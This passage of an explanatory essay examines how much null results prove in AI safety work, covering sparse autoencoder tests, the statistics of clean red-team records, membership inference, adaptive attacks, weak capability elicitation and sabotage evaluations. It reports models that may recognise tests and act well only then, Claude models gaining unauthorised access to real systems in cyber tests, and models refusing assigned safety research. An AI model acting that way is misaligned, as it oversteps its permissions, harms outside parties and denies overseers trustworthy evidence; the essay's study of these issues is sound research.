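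The 7% to 9% figure counts every feature equally, although the rarest were active only about three times in a million samples. The autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features. If they recovered exactly the most common 9%, those would account for about 59% of all the times any feature was active, and TopK's 43% would account for nearly 99%. Recovering the common features could be useful for a rough summary of what a model is doing, but it is less reassuring for safety, because a concept such as deceiving the user may be rare.

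Other synthetic tests suggest that the results depend heavily on the set-up. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a larger test with 16,384 features, some of them related to one another as "dog" is to "animal". Each latent was scored by F1 as a detector of its closest feature. Matryoshka autoencoders, one of the three types that did badly in the other test, scored highest of the autoencoders here, at about 0.88. Supervised linear probes reached 0.974, which shows that the information needed to detect the features was present.

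The results may differ partly because features are more crowded in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. A typical feature there has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. In SynthSAEBench the figure is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to the crowding from a billion features in Gemma-2-2B. The earlier test may therefore have been harder than reality in this respect and easier in others, since its features were independent. Nobody knows how closely either test resembles a real model.

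Settings also affect how many features an autoencoder finds. In a small synthetic model described in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a TopK autoencoder recovered 11% of the well-represented features when 13 latents could be active at once and 100% when only four could. It reproduced the activations most accurately with 13, so a team that tuned for accuracy, as most teams have, would have chosen the setting that recovered the fewest features of the four tested.

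### How much the usual scores can detect

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a negative control on real models. They trained autoencoders whose latent directions had to stay close to random starting points, and compared them with ordinary ones. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. If these measures showed whether an autoencoder has learned real features, the gaps should have been much larger.

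But these autoencoders were less restricted than "random" suggests. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn. When the directions were fully fixed, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and accuracy in reconstructing activations fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison. Only the probing scores stayed about the same. The control shows that good scores on these measures are weak evidence of real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe this result as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on autoencoders.

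### Stopping work as a decision

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for now, without claiming that autoencoders are useless. They said they might return to it if a promising direction appeared. Lowering a technique's priority can be the right decision even when the evidence about it is inconclusive, depending on what else the team could do, how much it has already tried and how easily it could change its mind.

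The decision was reasonable given the evidence available in March 2025. Autoencoders had lost on the team's own test, and the team knew of other negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. It acknowledged that no single failure was strong evidence, because any one task might suit autoencoders badly. But it argued that a major advance should have produced some clear wins by then, and the few that it knew of mostly came from narrow or artificial settings. The team had also given autoencoders a long trial, spending most of 2024 on them, as Neel Nanda recalls in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Other groups were still working on them, so a mistake by one team would not have ended the research.

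Some of the team's wider claims had less support. It extended its pessimism to related tools such as transcoders and crosscoders, which its experiments had not tested. It also suggested, as speculation, that the whole field had invested too much.

The later replies do not show that the decision was wrong, since even with the most favourable selection, Arad and colleagues' autoencoders scored about half as well as prompting. But they do show that AxBench measured one poor way of choosing and labelling latents, so its low scores should not be taken as the limit of what autoencoders can do. The synthetic tests made the standard ways of training autoencoders look worse, but also gave researchers a faster way to find out what is wrong with them.

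### Uses that the negative results leave open

A linear probe can only look for something that a person has thought of and can illustrate with examples. Autoencoders may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, such as when a model behaves strangely and its developers need ideas about the cause. None of the three negative studies tested this use directly. Smith and colleagues remained optimistic about it and mentioned early signs that autoencoders can help people audit models and form hypotheses about collections of text.

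The best evidence so far concerns faults in datasets. Besides the missing questions in the harmful-intent data, Kantamneni and colleagues found latents that picked out mislabelled ungrammatical sentences, and others showing that AI-written texts in one dataset ended in full stops more often than human-written ones. They could find the same faults with ordinary probes once they knew how to look, but it took more work. A fair test would be to give two groups the same flawed datasets and a few hours, let only one group use autoencoders, and count the faults each group finds.

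Research on autoencoders has continued elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic described a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), which introduced a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences, said that sparse autoencoders and similar tools had taught the company a great deal but that their outputs were still hard to read.

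## When an attack or a search for bad behaviour finds nothing

When a team attacks a model or searches it for bad behaviour, a null result is good news for the developer, who has little reason to question it. Supporters of a promising method that fails, by contrast, have a reason to look for faults in the experiment. A careless search is also more likely to find nothing than a careful one, so someone who wants reassurance can get it by testing few prompts, using outdated attacks or giving up early.

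Someone who claims that a model is safe should therefore have to show that the search would probably have found the bad behaviour if it existed, just as someone who claims that a technique works has to show an effect.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a tester gives a model n independent prompts and sees no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same rule applies to a tuning search in which every configuration fails. If 300 prompts produce no harmful answers, the rate is probably below about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers.

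If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, that limits its harm rate to 0.57%, or one in 174, according to Kaur's July 2026 study, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. That may not be very reassuring, since a model with that rate would give 5,700 harmful answers a day if it received a million similar requests. The result is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time. But AdvBench is too small to compare two models that rarely cause harm, because a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass them all 59% of the time.

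### How far a clean record should change beliefs

The upper limit does not show how much more confident a reader should be that a model is safe. For that, Kaur compares the harm rate p with an acceptable rate half as large. The likelihood ratio, which is a Bayes factor for two exact rates, is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and p = 1%, Λ is 0.073, so a clean record is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur expresses this in bits, each of which doubles the odds.

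| Higher harm rate | Evidence from 520 clean prompts | Odds in favour of half that rate, starting from even | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits | 14 to 1 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 bits | 1.3 to 1 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits | 1.03 to 1 | 46,049 |

These figures depend on the rival hypothesis. If the rival is a model that never gives a harmful answer, 520 prompts with no harmful answers favour it by 186 to 1 over a model with a 1% rate of harmful answers, but by only 1.7 to 1 over a model with a 0.1% rate. The result is therefore weak evidence about rare harms whichever rival is used.

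How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator then needs the odds to shift by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1% and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur also finds that at a rate of 1%, a clean record on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer, with 3.8 bits against 2.8. Both results favour the safer hypothesis here, since a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers in 520. But a clean record can't cancel out a known failure because, as Kaur notes, one reproducible failure is strong evidence that the model can produce the harmful output, while a clean record is hardly any evidence that it can't.

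### Why a high success rate is not enough

Red teams, groups that attack a system to test it, often report their attacks' success rate. To interpret a failed attack, a reader needs to know both the chance q₁ that the attack succeeds against an unsafe model and the chance q₀ that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failure is (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁) times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe.

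In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It is therefore nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one, so a failure gives 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. If the harm rate in question were 0.1%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence. Another campaign also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but it succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because its grader counts harmless answers as successes. It is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model, so its failure provides much less evidence.

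Testers can estimate q₁ with a positive control, by running the same attack on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. q₀ is harder to estimate because testers would need a model they already know to be acceptable.

### When the trials are not independent

The rule of three fails if the trials tend to succeed or fail together. If 30 prompts are tried in ten wordings each and the wording never affects the result, the 300 trials count as only 30, so a clean record limits the harm rate to about 10% instead of 1%. Correlation makes a clean record more likely at any given harm rate, so ignoring it makes a model look safer than the evidence warrants.

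Attacks by human experts are especially easy to miscount. An expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each in response to the model's previous answer, has completed one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first expert tried.

A clean record also applies only to prompts like the ones tested. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. We would expect this of prompts designed to imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with. Still, a clean record on these tests places no limit on the harm rate in ordinary use without some further assumption.

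### Membership inference: a null that partly survived

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. People use these attacks to check whether a model leaks private records or whether a company trained it on copyrighted work, so a failed attack can reassure a developer about both. Most rely on models' tendency to predict text they were trained on better than new text.

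*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. The models had up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text with a separate test set, so the researchers knew which texts the models had not been trained on. They measured how well each attack separated the two groups using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, scores on the Pile as a whole ranged from 0.51 to 0.56. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub.

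The researchers proposed two explanations. Language models are usually trained on each text only about once, among a huge number of others, so they memorise little of it. New documents also repeat many phrases from old ones, which makes the two hard to tell apart. About a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia test articles also appeared in the training data. A further test supported the first explanation. When the researchers attacked models that had gone through the same data several times, the attacks did better with each additional pass. The attacks could therefore detect memorisation when there was more of it.

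Duan and colleagues also explained why some earlier studies had reported success. Those studies had compared training texts with texts written after the model's training ended, so an attack could do well by recognising newer topics. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that counting words is enough to detect such differences. Word counting is a good negative control because it doesn't use the model, so it should do no better than chance if the test is fair.

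But the five attacks did not include the strongest kind known at the time, the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. In LiRA, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles more. Duan and colleagues left it out because training so many language models usually takes too much compute. Their null result therefore applied only to attacks that need less compute, and it was unclear whether stronger ones would also fail.

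Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to one billion parameters. With 128 reference models per attack, LiRA beat chance at every size, but its AUROC was at most 0.699 when the target models were trained once on each text and had the usual amount of data for their size. That score was for a model with 85 million parameters. For the largest model, the AUROC was 0.553, about the same as the best low-compute attack had scored on the 12-billion-parameter model. The two studies used different models and data, so the difference in attacks does not fully account for the difference in scores.

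This is a much better null result than the first, because the researchers also measured how the attack's success changed with the number of reference models. Going from one reference model to eight improved the AUROC by 13%, and going to 64 improved it by another 8%. Going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. More reference models would therefore hardly have helped, although a different kind of attack might still succeed.

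Unusual training conditions made models more vulnerable. Training one model on half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74. Another model reached 0.80 after ten passes. These results support the explanation that models memorise little from a single pass.

Some people can also be at risk even when an attack does poorly on average. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA, a membership inference attack, ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Yet Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with a meaningful probability. The easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So failing to extract a text does not show that membership inference will fail on it.

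Puerto and colleagues succeeded in another way, by combining weak signals from many texts. Their attack had an AUROC of 0.501 on single sentences from scientific papers and 0.943 on collections of 500 papers. An average difference too small to detect in one sentence can become clear over thousands of passages. The 0.943 figure is uncertain because only about 4,800 papers were outside the training data, enough for nine non-overlapping collections. The attack also needed 2,000 examples already known to be in or out of the training data, which an outsider may not have.

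The 2024 null result still shows that low-compute attacks reveal very little about whether a short text was in the training data, if the model saw it only once. The broader claim that membership inference does not work on language models has not held up. A person worried about a single record can take some comfort from the first finding, but a company that trained on a publisher's whole archive should not assume that nobody can detect it.

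### Attacks adapted to the defence

Research on image classifiers had already shown that a failed attack can be misleading. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The usual method follows the gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the classifier's error. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had recently accepted. Seven of them worked largely by making the gradient useless, for instance by adding steps that have no gradient or that vary at random. The standard attacks failed because they had no useful gradient to follow, but pictures that fool the classifier still existed.

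The three researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, for example by substituting a smooth approximation for a step that had no gradient. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The earlier null results accurately reported how standard attacks performed, but they were poor evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

They also recommended checks that work like positive controls. An attacker who can change the pixels without limit should always succeed, because they could replace the whole picture. If an attack fails even then, it is broken, and its failure under stricter limits is not evidence that the defence works. Likewise, a language model safeguard's resistance to a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence that it will resist new attacks designed for it.

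### Weak elicitation

Tests for dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do by giving it suitable instructions, tools and enough attempts. If the testers do this badly, a capable model looks harmless.

In 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported tests of whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. One test used four tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems from the evaluation group METR. A score of 0 means no improvement on the solution supplied with the task, and a score of 1 means matching an expert's solution. The model averaged 0.24. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's score for the previous model was 0.21, while METR had earlier obtained 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic's and METR's scores for the older model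 therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

Weak elicitation by Anthropic could explain the discrepancy, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, and Stein-Perlman had not investigated how METR calculated its figure. The scoring method could matter a great deal, because METR reported that most of the AI agents' solutions scored close to 0 but a few were very successful. For example, if one run in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1, but the best of eight runs scores 0.57 on average. Even 0.51 is well below the expert level, so the discrepancy alone doesn't prove that Anthropic's conclusion was wrong.

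In another test in the same system card, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic's threshold for concern was success in 20% of trials. The model succeeded in four of 30, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed four times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, so the claim that the true rate was below 20% had a severity of only about 0.74, even if the elicitation was perfect.

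Stein-Perlman describes a clearer failure of elicitation at Meta. Meta's researchers got low scores on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, and concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. When other researchers let a model reason step by step and use tools, the score on one of the tests rose from 5% to 100%.

### Models that recognise a test

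A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), as they report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. They asked the models to help with research such as making future models less inclined to preserve themselves. Each task gave the model opportunities to sabotage the work, but they found no sabotage by any of the four. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged every case in it to be a false alarm.

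The researchers call this initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, which is fair. They had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the grader on, so it is unclear how often the grader would miss one. A positive control would help, such as a model secretly instructed to sabotage some of the tasks. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also often refused to do the research, which gave testers fewer chances to see whether the models would sabotage it.

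To make the tests more realistic, Souly and colleagues imitated the software that Anthropic's coding assistant uses. When they ran ordinary tasks through it, even the best model could tell the results from real use only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests because they involved more sensitive situations than everyday work. When it reasoned in writing, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 17% of cases, compared with 36% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so this is another weak null result.

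A simple calculation shows why recognition matters so much. Let a be the chance that a model inclined to sabotage recognises this kind of test and behaves well throughout, and let q be the chance of catching it in each run otherwise. Then

P(clean record | inclined to sabotage) = a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ

As the number of runs n grows, this probability falls towards a but never below it. If a is 0.5, a clean record can at most double the odds that the model is safe, however many runs there are. More runs would help if the model recognised the test by chance in only some of them, but much less if the task itself revealed the test every time. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* acknowledges a related gap, that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it is confident of success.

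Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a different AISI test, in which a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. This does not contradict the earlier finding, which concerned other models and sabotage of research. But a small test can miss even behaviour this common. If each run had the same 21% chance of such actions, ten runs would show none about 10% of the time.

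Newer models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic investigated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so repeating it would not show which is right. Testers would need to vary how recognisable the test is, or find comparable cases in real use.

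### Searching records, and METR's review

Developers can look for such cases in records of their models' past actions. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other incidents as serious.

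The wider search is more convincing than the first because it also found the four known incidents again. But four incidents are a small positive control. A search that catches only 47% of incidents has a 5% chance of catching all four, so this one could be missing about half of all incidents. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search would catch other kinds of misconduct.

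Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on such null results to argue that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

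The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic removed nothing and their conclusions did not change. If, as they argue, the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable model will need new evidence that the risk is low, even if every search for misalignment still finds nothing.
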